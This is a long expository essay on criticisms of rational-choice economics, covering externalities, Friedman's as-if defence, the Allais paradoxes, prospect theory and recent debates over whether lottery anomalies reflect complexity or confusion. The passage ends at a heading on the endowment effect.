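# Do rational-choice economic models leave out psychology, pricing errors and external costs?

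## What the rational-choice model assumes, and what critics say it leaves out

In a rational-choice model, each person has consistent preferences and picks the best option they can afford. Economists use such models to predict how shoppers will respond to a tax, to put a money value on a cleaner river, and to judge whether a market serves the people who trade in it. Critics have attacked the approach for more than a century. In 1898 the American economist Thorstein Veblen mocked economic man as "a lightning calculator of pleasures and pains". Critics now also say that economists misread the prices people put on things, and that economic models omit costs that fall on people outside a transaction, especially climate damage.

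### Preferences, utility and a budget

In economics, a preference is a ranking of options. According to *Rationality in Economics* (Dhami and al-Nowaihi, 2018), a ranking is rational if it is complete and transitive. It is complete if, given any two options, the person finds one at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, the person is indifferent. The ranking is transitive if a person who finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, also finds x at least as good as z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea violates transitivity. Dhami and al-Nowaihi note that such a person breaks no law of logic and need not be irrational in a lawyer's or a psychologist's sense.

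If the ranking is also continuous, which roughly means that tiny changes in the options never make it jump, then a theorem guarantees that there is a function u such that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when the person finds x at least as good as y. Economists call u a utility function. It represents the ranking and need not measure pleasure. Adding ten to every value of u, or doubling every value, leaves the ranking unchanged.

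The model's other component is the budget constraint. A person with income m, buying two goods at prices p and q, can afford any quantities x and y for which px + qy ≤ m. The model predicts that the person will choose the affordable combination with the highest utility.

Suppose a woman would pay at most 9 dollars for her first kilo of cherries in a month, 7 for a second, 5 for a third and 3 for a fourth. These amounts are her willingness to pay. (Her willingness to accept is the least she would take to give a kilo up.) If the shop charges 5 dollars a kilo, she buys three, because the third is worth what it costs her and a fourth would be worth only 3 dollars. She spends 15 dollars on fruit she values at 21. From the price we can infer how much she values the last kilo she buys, but not the first. Her neighbour may like cherries far more and buy ten kilos, but he too stops when one more is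 no longer worth 5 dollars to him. This is why economists treat a market price as a measure of value at the margin. Inferring what people want from what they choose, as we did here, is called revealed preference.

The rational-choice assumptions don't require people to be selfish. The options in a ranking can include what other people get, and Dhami and al-Nowaihi show that the same theorem then yields a utility function for someone who cares about others. Levine (2012) defends mainstream economists in *Is Behavioral Economics Doomed?*, writing that they do presume unlimited self-control, but not unlimited rationality or unbounded selfishness. The definitions support him on selfishness better than economists' practice does. According to Dhami and al-Nowaihi, neoclassical economists mostly modelled people as caring only about their own consumption until behavioural economists changed the habit.

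This flexibility makes the model harder to test. If economists can add a taste for giving whenever someone gives, no gift could count as evidence against the model. Amartya Sen made this criticism in 1977. He distinguished sympathy, where another person's gain makes the giver feel better, from commitment, where people act on a principle even though they would have been happier doing otherwise. If a child takes the smaller apple out of politeness and then sulks, the choice is weak evidence of which apple the child wanted.

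### When competitive markets are efficient

Economists call an outcome efficient when nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off. Their central result about markets is that competition leads to such an outcome when several conditions hold. Buyers and sellers must all be too small to move prices, they must know what they are trading, and everything they care about must have a market. There must also be no externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside the deal and are not included in the price.

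At a price of 5 dollars a kilo, cherry growers expand until one more kilo would cost 5 dollars to produce, because they would lose money on any kilo after that. Buyers stop when one more kilo is worth 5 dollars to them. No buyer and grower can then find a further trade that benefits both. The outcome may still be grossly unfair. A market in which one family owns nearly everything can pass the test, because any transfer to the poor would leave that family worse off.

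If spray from the orchard runs into a neighbour's well and does 2 dollars of damage for every kilo grown, the woman's third kilo is still worth 5 dollars to her and still costs the grower 5, but its full cost is 7. Society loses 2 dollars on it. Her second kilo, worth 7 dollars, just breaks even. She should therefore buy two kilos, but she buys three, so the market fails even though everyone is perfectly rational.

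Economists have long known about external costs such as pollution, and Arthur Pigou was proposing taxes on them by 1920. Berg and Gigerenzer (2010), in *As-If Behavioral Economics*, stress how heavily the efficiency result depends on the assumption that people affect one another only through prices. Anyone who cites the result to defend an unregulated polluting industry ignores this assumption. But the assumption is explicit in the theorem, so it is hard to argue that economic theory has no place for pollution.

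### Three complaints, and three meanings of "left out"

Modern critics say that economists ignore how people think, misjudge how people price goods, and omit the costs that people impose on others. Each criticism can be true or false, depending on where one looks for what is supposedly missing.

The theory itself may leave some things out, most plainly the limits on people's attention and ability to calculate. Dhami and al-Nowaihi give the example of a person planning forty years of saving, with income and spending each either high or low every year. The textbook method, reasoning backwards from the last year, could require up to 2^40 calculations, more than a trillion. They add that people still did not reason backwards when experimenters cut the problem to three years, which requires at most eight calculations. Emotions are a less serious omission. The axioms don't include them, but a theorist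 could let a person's ranking of options vary with mood and keep the rest of the theory.

Economists may also leave something out of the models they use in practice even though the theory has room for it, as they did for decades with concern for other people. Similarly, an economist estimating the demand for petrol may not need a term for air pollution. The omission becomes a problem only when someone uses that model to decide how much petrol people should burn.

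Government officials can also leave out a harm when they add up a proposed rule's costs and benefits, even if economists have a well-developed theory of the harm and published estimates of its size. Because the omission is the officials' decision, a better theory of human choice would not reverse it.

### Friedman's billiard player

The best-known reply to the psychological complaint is Friedman's *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953). It remains the most cited and most controversial piece of methodological writing in twentieth-century economics, according to the front matter of a later Cambridge volume of essays about it, also titled *The Methodology of Positive Economics*. Friedman answered what he called the "perennial" criticism that orthodox theory is unrealistic by arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions.

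Friedman illustrated this with an expert billiard player. One could predict the player's shots very well by supposing that he made them "as if he knew the complicated mathematical formulas" for the paths of the balls, could judge angles by eye, and could calculate very quickly. Nobody believes that he does this, but the hypothesis is credible because a player who could not somehow reach much the same result would not be an expert. Friedman argued that economists may likewise treat people as if they maximised utility, whatever goes on in their heads.

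A critic on the economics site Evonomics objects that the analogy "tells us nothing about billiard players" and that the argument is circular. A writer for Mises Wire draws a comparison with phlogiston, the substance early chemists believed burning things gave off. By Friedman's test, one could fault phlogiston theory only for inaccurate predictions, not because phlogiston does not exist.

Friedman would probably have accepted both descriptions of his view. The word "expert" is a bigger problem for his argument. We can infer that expert billiard players make near-perfect shots because bad players drop out of the professional game. Similarly, firms that keep losing money close. But consumers are not filtered this way, since a person who picks a poor mortgage remains a consumer.

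Practice might take the place of a filter, and decent evidence suggests that it sometimes does. Levine describes an experiment he ran with Thomas Palfrey at the University of California, Los Angeles. They divided students into two unequal parties and held elections with three to fifty-one participants. Each member of the winning party received 37 cents, and a tie split the prize. Each student also drew a private cost of voting between zero and 18.5 cents. A rational student votes only if that cost is below a cut-off, but the right cut-off depends on how many others will vote, which depends on their cut-offs. Levine and Palfrey needed a computer to find the solution, whereas the students had no computer but could learn over fifty elections each. In their 2007 article, Levine and Palfrey reported that turnout fell as electorates grew and rose when contests were close, as the theory predicts,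 although students in large elections voted more often than predicted.

So people can get close to an answer they could never calculate, but these people had fifty attempts, with quick feedback and small stakes. Berg and Gigerenzer point to choices such as buying a house, choosing a career or deciding whom to marry, in which a person knows only a tiny fraction of the options. Most people make these choices very few times.

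The "as if" defence has a further limit, which follows from Friedman's own starting point, John Neville Keynes's distinction between positive science, which concerns what is, and normative science, which concerns what ought to be. Friedman's essay is about positive economics, but economists also use rational-choice models to judge welfare. When an agency decides whether a bridge is worth building, it treats what people would pay to cross as the benefit they would get from crossing. Good traffic forecasts are not enough to justify that step, because the preferences in the model also have to be the ones that matter for people's lives. A model could predict cigarette sales perfectly and still leave open whether smokers are better off for smoking. Behavioural economists are still working out how to measure welfare when people choose by mistake.

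### Shoppers who choose at random

In his 1962 article "Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory", Gary Becker tried to derive the law of demand, the rule that people buy less of a good when its price rises, without assuming that anyone is rational (Langlois 2009, *Irrational Behavior and Rational Addiction*). Becker later became famous for applying rational choice to crime and family life.

A demand curve can slope downwards even if people choose what to buy at random. Suppose each person in a large crowd has an income of 100 and spends all of it on two goods, X and Y, which cost 1 each. If each person picks a point on the budget line at random, with every point equally likely, purchases of X range evenly from 0 to 100 and average 50. If the price of X then doubles, the most anyone can buy is 50, and the average falls to 25. In general, the average purchase of X is m/(2p), where m is income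 and p is the price of X.

Part of that fall occurs because the crowd's money buys less. Becker removed this part by raising incomes enough for people to afford the old average basket. Fifty units of each good now cost 150. With 150 to spend, nobody can buy more than 75 units of X, and the average is 37.5, still well below 50. Habit leads to a similar result. People who always buy what they bought last time will do so until the price rise puts their usual basket out of reach, and the heaviest buyers of X reach that limit first.

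Becker's result implies that the law of demand can hold even if psychologists' criticisms of rational choice are right. But it also weakens the case for assuming that consumers are rational, because if shoppers who choose at random also obey the law of demand, then the law is not evidence that shoppers optimise.

Extending the example shows why this matters for welfare. Consider a careful shopper whose utility is x multiplied by y. To maximize it, she spends half her income on each good, so she buys 50 units of X at a price of 1 and 25 at a price of 2. At every price she buys exactly what the random crowd buys on average, so an economist could not tell from total sales which kind of shopper the market contained. Now suppose the members of the crowd have her tastes but still choose at random. At the original prices, someone who chooses 10 units of X and 90 of Y reaches a utility of 900. The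 careful shopper could reach 900 by buying 30 of each, on an income of 60, so the random shopper has in effect lost 40 of their 100. The average loss over the whole budget line is about 21. The two models therefore make identical predictions for the market but imply very different levels of welfare, and Friedman's test offers no way to choose between them.

Israel Kirzner raised a different objection soon after Becker's article appeared. Becker's shoppers take prices as given, so somebody else has to set those prices and change them when goods pile up unsold. Kirzner thought this required people who act purposefully and learn from failed plans. Later work weakened his point for at least one kind of market. In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders in an experimental auction with computer programs that made random bids and offers and were barred only from trading at a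 loss. Prices still moved close to the competitive level, which suggests that the auction's rules produced much of the result economists usually credit to clever traders.

### Critics and defenders

Many defenders reply that the critics are attacking a subject economists no longer practise. Diane Coyle made this case in Prospect's *In defence of the economists* (2018), replying to Howard Reed's call for a fresh start in economics. She described most modern economics as empirical testing, citing papers she had recently read on topics including a sugar tax, tenancy reform in West Bengal and railways in colonial India. "Economics does not require that people be rational, calculating automatons," she wrote. She likened Reed's critique to condemning physics because an introductory textbook ignores friction, and said it showed nearly all of the economist Chris Auld's "Eighteen Signs you're reading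 bad criticism of economics". She conceded that the profession is "too white, male and posh", that macroeconomics is troubled, and that researchers are sometimes cavalier about inferring causes from data.

Wren-Lewis (2016), in *heterodox economists and mainstream*, similarly argued that mainstream economics is not tied to particular assumptions in principle or in practice, but added that economists are often too reluctant to use their freedom to choose others. He comes close to conceding that the criticism holds for applied models, though not for the theory.

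The critics responded to a later book by Coyle in WEA Commentaries' *On Diane Coyle's Cogs and Monsters* (2021). They wrote that they had noticed how the mainstream had changed over the past two or three decades, but still found far too much of it built on the old neoclassical method.

The dispute resumed in the autumn of 2026, when Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers in President Obama's second term, wrote on X that the fatal challenge to heterodox economics (schools outside the mainstream) is that there is no orthodox economics to oppose. Galbraith (2026), in *Eine fatale Herausforderung für die Mainstream-Ökonomik*, called this a half-truth. He agreed that the old structure of rationality, competition and general equilibrium no longer serves as a working theory, although textbooks are still built on it. In his view, a patchwork of after-the-fact corrections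 and diluted heterodox ideas has replaced it. Lars Syll, a Swedish economist and persistent critic of the mainstream, opened *Challenging mainstream economics* (Syll, 2026) by quoting Galbraith's answer. Two weeks later, he opened *How 'New Keynesian' economics betrays Keynes* (Syll, 2026) by quoting the claim that mainstream theorists gave up on the real world long ago and let models stand in for evidence.

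These criticisms are in tension, since it is odd to blame the mainstream for keeping the old method if it has lost its theoretical core. They fit together better if Galbraith is describing the variety of current research and the others are describing how theorists work. Coyle's list of papers is good evidence about applied economics but provides little evidence about theory.

Bernstein (2026), in *Econo-cops...and Robbers*, describes two cases in which evidence changed mainstream economists' views. He recalls learning as a student that minimum wages backfire and that trade makes everyone better off. Research later found that moderate minimum wages raise pay with little job loss, and studies of Chinese imports showed lasting harm to displaced workers. Most economists now accept both findings. This supports Coyle's view that the profession follows the data, although by Bernstein's account it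 had taught the wrong answer on minimum wages for decades.

Berg and Gigerenzer argue that behavioural economists promise more realistic psychology but then do what Friedman did. In prospect theory, the best-known behavioural account of risky choice, people still weight and add up every possible outcome of every gamble. In a well-known model of fairness by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, people maximise a utility function with extra terms for being ahead of others and for being behind them. Berg and Gigerenzer doubt that anybody decides how to treat a friend by computing such a sum. They also call the evidence circular. When a player in an experiment shares money equally, the economist infers a positive weight on fairness, then uses that weight to explain the sharing. Because extra parameters always improve the fit to existing data, Berg and Gigerenzer ask for predictions about new data, which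 they say behavioural economists seldom attempt.

Berg and Gigerenzer also objected that, as of 2010, behavioural economists had documented many departures from the axioms but had produced almost no evidence that people who depart from them earn less, have worse health or die sooner. Without such evidence, a violation of transitivity shows that the model misdescribes someone, but not that the person has made a mistake.

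## Choosing between gambles

Since the 1950s, economists have known of choices in which many people violate the standard theory of decision-making under uncertainty. Most economists now accept that these violations occur, but they disagree about the cause. People may have tastes about risk that the theory doesn't allow for, or they may make mistakes because gambles are hard to value.

### Expected utility and the independence axiom

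A gamble, which economists also call a lottery, is a list of prizes with a probability for each. Its expected utility is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, then added up:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The theory predicts that people choose the gamble with the highest expected utility. Suppose a woman's utility is the square root of what she wins. A coin toss that pays 100 dollars on heads and nothing on tails then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Twenty-five dollars for certain also gives her a utility of 5, so 25 dollars is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she values as much as the toss. Economists call her risk-averse because she values the toss at less than its average payoff of 50 dollars. A risk-neutral person would value it at exactly 50 dollars.

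In expected utility theory, a person's caution about gambles comes entirely from the curvature of her utility function. The theory weights each outcome's utility by its probability, so a 10% chance of a prize always counts ten times as much as a 1% chance.

Expected utility theory goes back to a 1944 theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the theorem's modern form, people maximise expected utility if their ranking of gambles is complete, transitive and continuous and satisfies the independence axiom. Under this axiom, someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B must also prefer a chance r of getting A to the same chance r of getting B, if the remaining probability leads to the same outcome in both cases.

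The axiom sounds reasonable. In a raffle, for example, one ticket in four might win A or B, whichever the holder named beforehand, while the other tickets win nothing. Her choice matters only if her ticket wins, and she already knows whether she prefers A or B.

### Two choices that no utility function fits

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between a certain 3,000 Israeli pounds (roughly a family's monthly income at the time) and an 80% chance of 4,000. Of these people, 80% chose the certain 3,000. When the same people chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the chance of 4,000.

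Set the utility of winning nothing to zero, which changes no ranking. A person who takes the sure 3,000 in the first choice reveals that

u(3,000) > 0.80 × u(4,000)

and a person who takes the 4,000 gamble in the second reveals that

0.20 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000).

Multiplying the second line by four gives 0.80 × u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first. This is true for any u, so no degree of risk aversion can explain both choices. At least 45% of respondents must have made both, since 80% and 65% add up to 145%.

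The French economist Maurice Allais proposed problems of this kind as thought experiments in 1953. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, credit him with both the "common ratio" problem above, in which the second choice scales down both probabilities by the same factor, and a "common consequence" problem. In the common consequence problem, a person first chooses between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The person then chooses between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose the certain million first and then the 10% chance of five million. These choices are inconsistent under expected utility theory, because subtracting 0.89 × u(1 million) from both sides of the first comparison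 gives the second.

Allais concluded that sensible people break the independence axiom and that economists should therefore stop treating it as a requirement of rationality. The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading defender of expected utility, had made the inconsistent choices himself when he first saw the problem. He then rewrote it as a raffle with 100 numbered tickets, noticed that 89 of them paid the same whichever option he chose, and decided that his second choice had been an error. Much of the current argument is about whether Allais or Savage was right.

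A practical argument supports Savage's side. Suppose a woman with the majority's preferences holds a raffle ticket with a 25% chance of winning 3,000. She would pay a little to exchange the prize for an 80% chance of 4,000, because that gives her a 20% chance of 4,000 overall. If her ticket then wins, she would pay again to exchange the gamble for the sure 3,000. She has now paid twice for the prize her original ticket would have given her anyway. The usual reply is that she could foresee this and stick to her plan of keeping the gamble, although that would mean acting against her preferences at the last step.

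The majority pattern refutes expected utility but not the rational-choice model as a whole, because a person can rank all four gambles completely and transitively and still violate independence. Another result in the same article is stronger evidence against that model. Kahneman and Tversky told 141 people about a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending in the first stage with nothing. Those who reached the second stage would get either 3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of 4,000, but they had to choose between these before the game began. The overall odds were the same as in the second choice above, yet 78% now preferred the 3,000. The majority preference had reversed because the description had changed.

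### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky proposed prospect theory to explain these choices. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and estimated its parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford.

In the theory, a person first frames the gamble, which includes setting a reference point, often what she has now. She then treats each outcome as a gain or loss from that point. In expected utility theory, as economists usually apply it, she would instead consider her total wealth after the gamble.

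She then puts a value on each gain or loss. With the median parameters from the 1992 experiment, the value function is

v(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x

v(−x) = −2.25 × x^0.88 for a loss of x

Because the exponent is below 1, the step from winning 100 dollars to winning 200 matters less than the step from nothing to 100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the extra weight on a loss compared with a gain of the same size. (Loss aversion also became the standard explanation of why owners ask more for a coffee mug than buyers will pay.)

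She also replaces each probability p with a decision weight. For gains the formula is

w(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

and for losses 0.69 takes the place of 0.61. For gains, this raises a 1% chance to a weight of 0.055 and lowers a 50% chance to 0.42 and a 99% chance to 0.91. The last percentage point before certainty therefore counts for a great deal. Finally, she multiplies values by weights and adds them up.

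In a coin toss that wins 150 dollars or loses 100, the gain has a value of 150^0.88 = 82.2 and a weight of 0.421, so it contributes 34.6. The loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88 = −129.5 and a weight of 0.454, so it contributes −58.8. The total is −24.2, so a person with these parameters would refuse the bet, even though it would earn her 25 dollars on average. She would need a possible win of about 274 dollars to accept, while the median student in the experiment asked for only 202. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formulas to each student separately and reported the median of each parameter, so the medians together may not describe any one student.

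The formulas reproduce the 1979 choices. Certainty has a weight of 1 and an 80% chance has a weight of 0.61, so a sure 3,000 has a value of 1,148, compared with 898 for an 80% chance of 4,000. The weights for 25% and 20% chances are closer, at 0.29 and 0.26, so a 20% chance of 4,000 has a higher value (386) than a 25% chance of 3,000 (334).

The 1979 version needed a change to handle gambles with many prizes. Suppose a gamble has 100 slightly different prizes, all just under 100 dollars, each with a 1% chance. If each prize had a weight of 0.055, the weights would total 5.5 and the gamble would look much better than 100 dollars for certain. In the 1992 version, the weight on a gain is w(the chance of doing at least that well) minus w(the chance of doing better). For a gamble with no losses, these weights add up to 1.

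Expected utility theory has particular trouble explaining caution over small sums. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or winning 110, however rich she was. Under the theory, the next 110 dollars must be worth less to her than the last 100, so the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with every 210 dollars of wealth. After 21,000 dollars, it would be less than a ten-thousandth of what it was. Matthew Rabin published this argument in 2000 and showed that she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing 1,000 dollars or winning any sum, however large, which hardly anyone would do. Loss aversion explains the small refusal without implying the large one, because the reference point moves with her wealth.

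Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern the theory's most distinctive implication. People take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid risks when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. The table compares the students' median answers with what the formulas give.

| Gamble | Average outcome | Median certainty equivalent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $14 | $10 |
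| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $78 | $77 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$84 | −$83 |

The first row resembles buying a lottery ticket and the third resembles buying insurance. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students. But their individual answers were noisy. When they valued the same gambles on another day, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

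### The same questions in 19 countries

Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 study in 2020 with 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. They kept the original questions, adjusted the sums to current local currencies, and had every participant answer every question. The original result replicated for 94% of the questions, though the effects were often smaller. Of the 13 theoretical comparisons between questions, 12 held. The money was hypothetical, as it was in 1979.

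In the commentary *Replications will not help*, Nilsson, Juslin and a third author praise the study's methods but reject its conclusion. They argue that choices between lotteries largely test how well people handle numbers and don't reveal stable attitudes to risk. They note that the effects were strongest in the countries with the most education. They also note that individuals typically show little more than half of the paradoxes, so a pattern in the averages may describe few people. Simulations, they add, can reproduce the 1979 results from quite different individual behaviour.

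The point about individuals is good. The point about education is harder to interpret. If the paradoxes were simply errors by people who are bad with numbers, we would expect education to weaken them. A more natural explanation is that people who don't understand the questions answer haphazardly, which hides any pattern in the others' answers.

Ruggeri and colleagues also tested the same numbers as in 1979, but the pattern depends on the numbers used. Berg and Gigerenzer had asked behavioural economists to predict new data, and prospect theory does less well at this. McGranaghan and colleagues found that earlier experiments on Allais's two problems had mostly used figures close to the classic ones. They recruited 2,102 people and varied the probabilities widely. Both of Allais's effects appeared near the classic figures. Across much of the remaining range, the common ratio effect was modest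 and the common consequence effect was reversed, with people more cautious in the second choice than in the first. People also preferred mixtures of a sure payment and a gamble to either alone. The leading alternatives to expected utility, including prospect theory, do not predict this combination of results. However, the most common individual pattern accounted for only 15% of observations.

McGranaghan and colleagues instead propose a model called "upside potential", in which people trade off the total chance of winning something against the expected value of what they might win. Camila Farres, Ted O'Donoghue and Charles Sprenger then tested gambles with a single prize more thoroughly. According to the abstract of their September 2026 talk, which Roth (2026) posted in *Psychology and Economics at Stanford SITE*, attitudes to risk depend mostly on how the two options' probabilities compare,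 and little on how large the probabilities are. That fits upside potential but not prospect theory, in which a 10% chance of a prize has the same weight whatever the alternative is.

### Gambles with the risk taken out

If the fourfold pattern comes from people's feelings about risk, it should vanish when there is no risk. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested this with sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes held 25 dollars each and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, a participant received the contents of one box drawn at random. In the "mirror" version, the participant received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is 22.50 dollars for certain. Anyone who values this mirror at anything other than 22.50 dollars has made a mistake.

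The 184 people in Oprea's main online sample valued twelve lotteries and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a rising list of simple amounts. They overvalued mirrors that resembled unlikely gains and undervalued those that resembled likely gains, and did the reverse for losses. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong. People who made larger errors with mirrors also tended to value lotteries further from their average payout. The correlation was 0.62 for departures in the direction prospect theory predicts. Only 14% of participants showed the pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors.

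Oprea concluded that the pattern mostly reflects complexity, the effort of combining several numbers into one value, and that economists should not build it into their measures of welfare. Making the arithmetic easier changed little, so he thinks people avoided the effort of setting up the problem at all, rather than just calculating badly. The pattern did weaken among students with five times the incentives, and apparent loss aversion in mirrors fell to 54% of its strength in lotteries.

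Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu re-analysed Oprea's data in 2025. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn attributes Oprea's result to confusion among participants. Before the valuations, participants answered four multiple-choice questions about a lottery and four about its mirror, and 75% of them made at least one error. Among the 25% who made no errors, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuation of a lottery followed prospect theory.

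Simonsohn also found that 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of 25 dollars above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Such confusion can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. A 10% chance of 25 dollars is worth 2.50 on average, near the bottom of the list of amounts, so someone who clicks at random will usually overvalue it. The same person will usually undervalue a 90% chance, which is worth 22.50. When people instead choose between two options, random answers push the share choosing each one towards 50%. In Wu's experiment, which used such two-way choices, people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones when they faced lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors.

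Oprea (2025) replied in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the re-analysis depends on using the median. Among participants who made no errors on the questions, the average mirror valuation still departs from the true value in the direction prospect theory predicts, about 75% of all departures are in that direction, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remains strong. He designed the questions to teach people the rules, with unlimited attempts and corrections, and the error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half from the first to the last. He also said his claim is that people use the same flawed shortcuts for lotteries and mirrors, and denied having claimed that the two are the same.

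The median reflects the typical participant who understood the rules and valued the mirrors correctly, while the mean also reflects a minority whose errors were lopsided. Careless errors would be lopsided too, because a $2.50 mirror can be overvalued by far more than it can be undervalued. The mean therefore can't show whether the errors came from a systematic shortcut or from inattention. The correlation can't show this either, because a person who is careless with mirrors is probably careless with lotteries.

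The argument also casts more doubt on some of the evidence for prospect theory than on the rest. Tversky and Kahneman derived their 1992 figures from comparisons with a range of sure amounts, so a pull towards the middle of the range could have inflated the fourfold pattern. That pull could not have produced the 1979 choices. Random answers would move an 80% majority towards an even split, which looks like part of the common ratio effect, but random answers alone would not produce a 65% majority the other way.

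In a larger experiment, reported in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) used bags of coloured tickets, and participants filled in a table of the odds and prize for each colour. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of 30 dollars, or between the same two prizes with each probability cut to one-fifth. They took the safe option in 74% of the choices that included a sure sum, and 15 percentage points less often when both options were uncertain. In matching tasks without risk, both patterns were far weaker among people who understood that there was no risk. This was true both when the researchers made the instructions clearer on this point and when they looked only at tasks that participants had described correctly. The results support the critics' view that confusion produced much of the resemblance between lotteries and mirrors.

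Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts Oprea's basic finding but rejects the inference Oprea draws from it. Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1979 that the pattern must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences", and never held that it was rational. They also based the value function partly on how people perceive brightness, temperature and riskless gains, so they never confined the pattern to risk. Wakker argues that finding the same distortions in riskless mirrors supports prospect theory, and that complexity is one reason the theory works. He blames much of the confusion on the word "preference". Most economists use it for whatever people choose, including mistakes, whereas Oprea reserves it for rankings that should count towards a person's welfare. Under Oprea's definition, Oprea's main claim repeats what Kahneman and Tversky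 had already said.

Wakker is right about the 1979 article. But many later economists did treat loss aversion and probability weighting as tastes, and Oprea's argument is a serious challenge to that view.

### Noise and complexity

Economists have since looked more closely at why gambles are hard to value. *Behavioral Signatures of Cognitive Noise* (Oprea and Woodford, 2026) reviews research based on the idea that the mind registers numbers imprecisely. Someone with a vague sense of a probability does well to adjust her estimate towards a typical value. If she gives 70% of the weight to her impression and 30% to a default guess of one half, on average she will treat a 10% chance as 22% and a 90% chance as 78%. To an observer this would look like probability weighting, but she has no special feelings about small chances and is making sensible use of poor information.

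This is close to Simonsohn's explanation of the mirrors. He says he would use the term "measurement error" for what Oprea calls complexity, and the two agree that such error can be mistaken for probability weighting. They disagree about how common it is. Better experiments will remove the error if it comes from confusing instructions, but if it comes from the way people handle numbers, it will also occur when they choose a pension or an insurance policy.

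Theorists are also trying to define complexity precisely. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) defines a lottery as complex when it is hard to approximate by a sure payment, regardless of the other options. Other economists locate the difficulty in the comparison, which is harder when each option is better in some respects and worse in others. *Decomposing the Cost of Complexity Under Risk* (2026) considers a prize x with probability p that is split into two prizes, x and slightly less than x, each with probability p/2. The split hardly changes the lottery's expected utility, but experiments show that such splits can alter people's choices. The proposed model therefore subtracts from expected utility a cost that depends only on how the probability is divided. In one version, a sure payment has no such cost.

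A model of this kind could explain the 1979 choices without assuming that people distort probabilities. A risk-neutral person who marks down every two-outcome gamble by 250 pounds would value the 80% chance of 4,000 at 3,200 − 250 = 2,950 and take the sure 3,000. In the second choice, both options are gambles, so she would mark down both. She would value the 20% chance of 4,000 at 800 − 250 = 550 and the 25% chance of 3,000 at 750 − 250 = 500, and take the first. Whether she has made a mistake depends on what the 250 pounds represent. If she finds valuing gambles tiring, she may be right to avoid it, but someone could still make her better off by doing the sums for her.

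Noise also matters for an older and more radical doubt, that people have no stable preferences between gambles and make them up as they answer. The main evidence was that people choose the safer of two gambles more often than they put a higher price on it. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* that stable preferences can produce this gap if people answer noisily and differ from one another. Between 80% and 90% of the experiments they examined fit that account. But when they used richer data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of data. The departures had no consistent direction, with choices looking more cautious than valuations in about half of the groups and less cautious in the other half.

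### A preference to respect or a mistake to correct

The dispute affects how economists judge people's welfare. In the 1992 experiment, the median student considered a 5% chance of losing $100 as bad as a certain loss of $8, though the average loss is only $5. Suppose a shop sells her a warranty against that loss for $7. If she gives small chances extra weight because that is her preference, the warranty leaves her $1 better off. If she does so by mistake, and would otherwise value the risk at its average loss, it leaves her $2 worse off, and a regulator might reasonably want the shop to show her the odds.

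Wakker and Oprea largely agree about what to do in such a case, though they disagree about prospect theory. Oprea wants economists to leave the pattern out when they design policy. In 2001, Wakker, Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto proposed doing this by using prospect theory to remove the effects of probability weighting and loss aversion from people's answers and recover their underlying preferences.

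The case for the correction depends on evidence that these choices are mistakes, and the available tests conflict. Bernheim and colleagues applied three tests to the common ratio effect. The first checked whether people understood the odds. It gave no evidence that the effect was a mistake, since the effect was 15 percentage points among choices with correct tables and only 8 among those with incorrect ones. The second compared gambles with riskless tasks, as Oprea did, and suggested that the effect was a mistake. The third asked people how confident they felt, and suggested that the people who did not show the effect were the ones making a mistake. Bernheim and colleagues found serious flaws in the second and third tests. The first was more reliable, but it missed many plainly wrong choices in the riskless tasks, so it cannot rule out that the effect is a mistake.

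## Coffee mugs: buying prices and selling prices

Students who own a coffee mug typically ask at least twice as much for it as other students will pay, even though a mug involves no probabilities and so should be easier to value than a gamble. The economist Richard Thaler named this pattern the endowment effect in 1980. Economists still disagree about whether owning something changes how much a person values it.

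### When the two prices should be close

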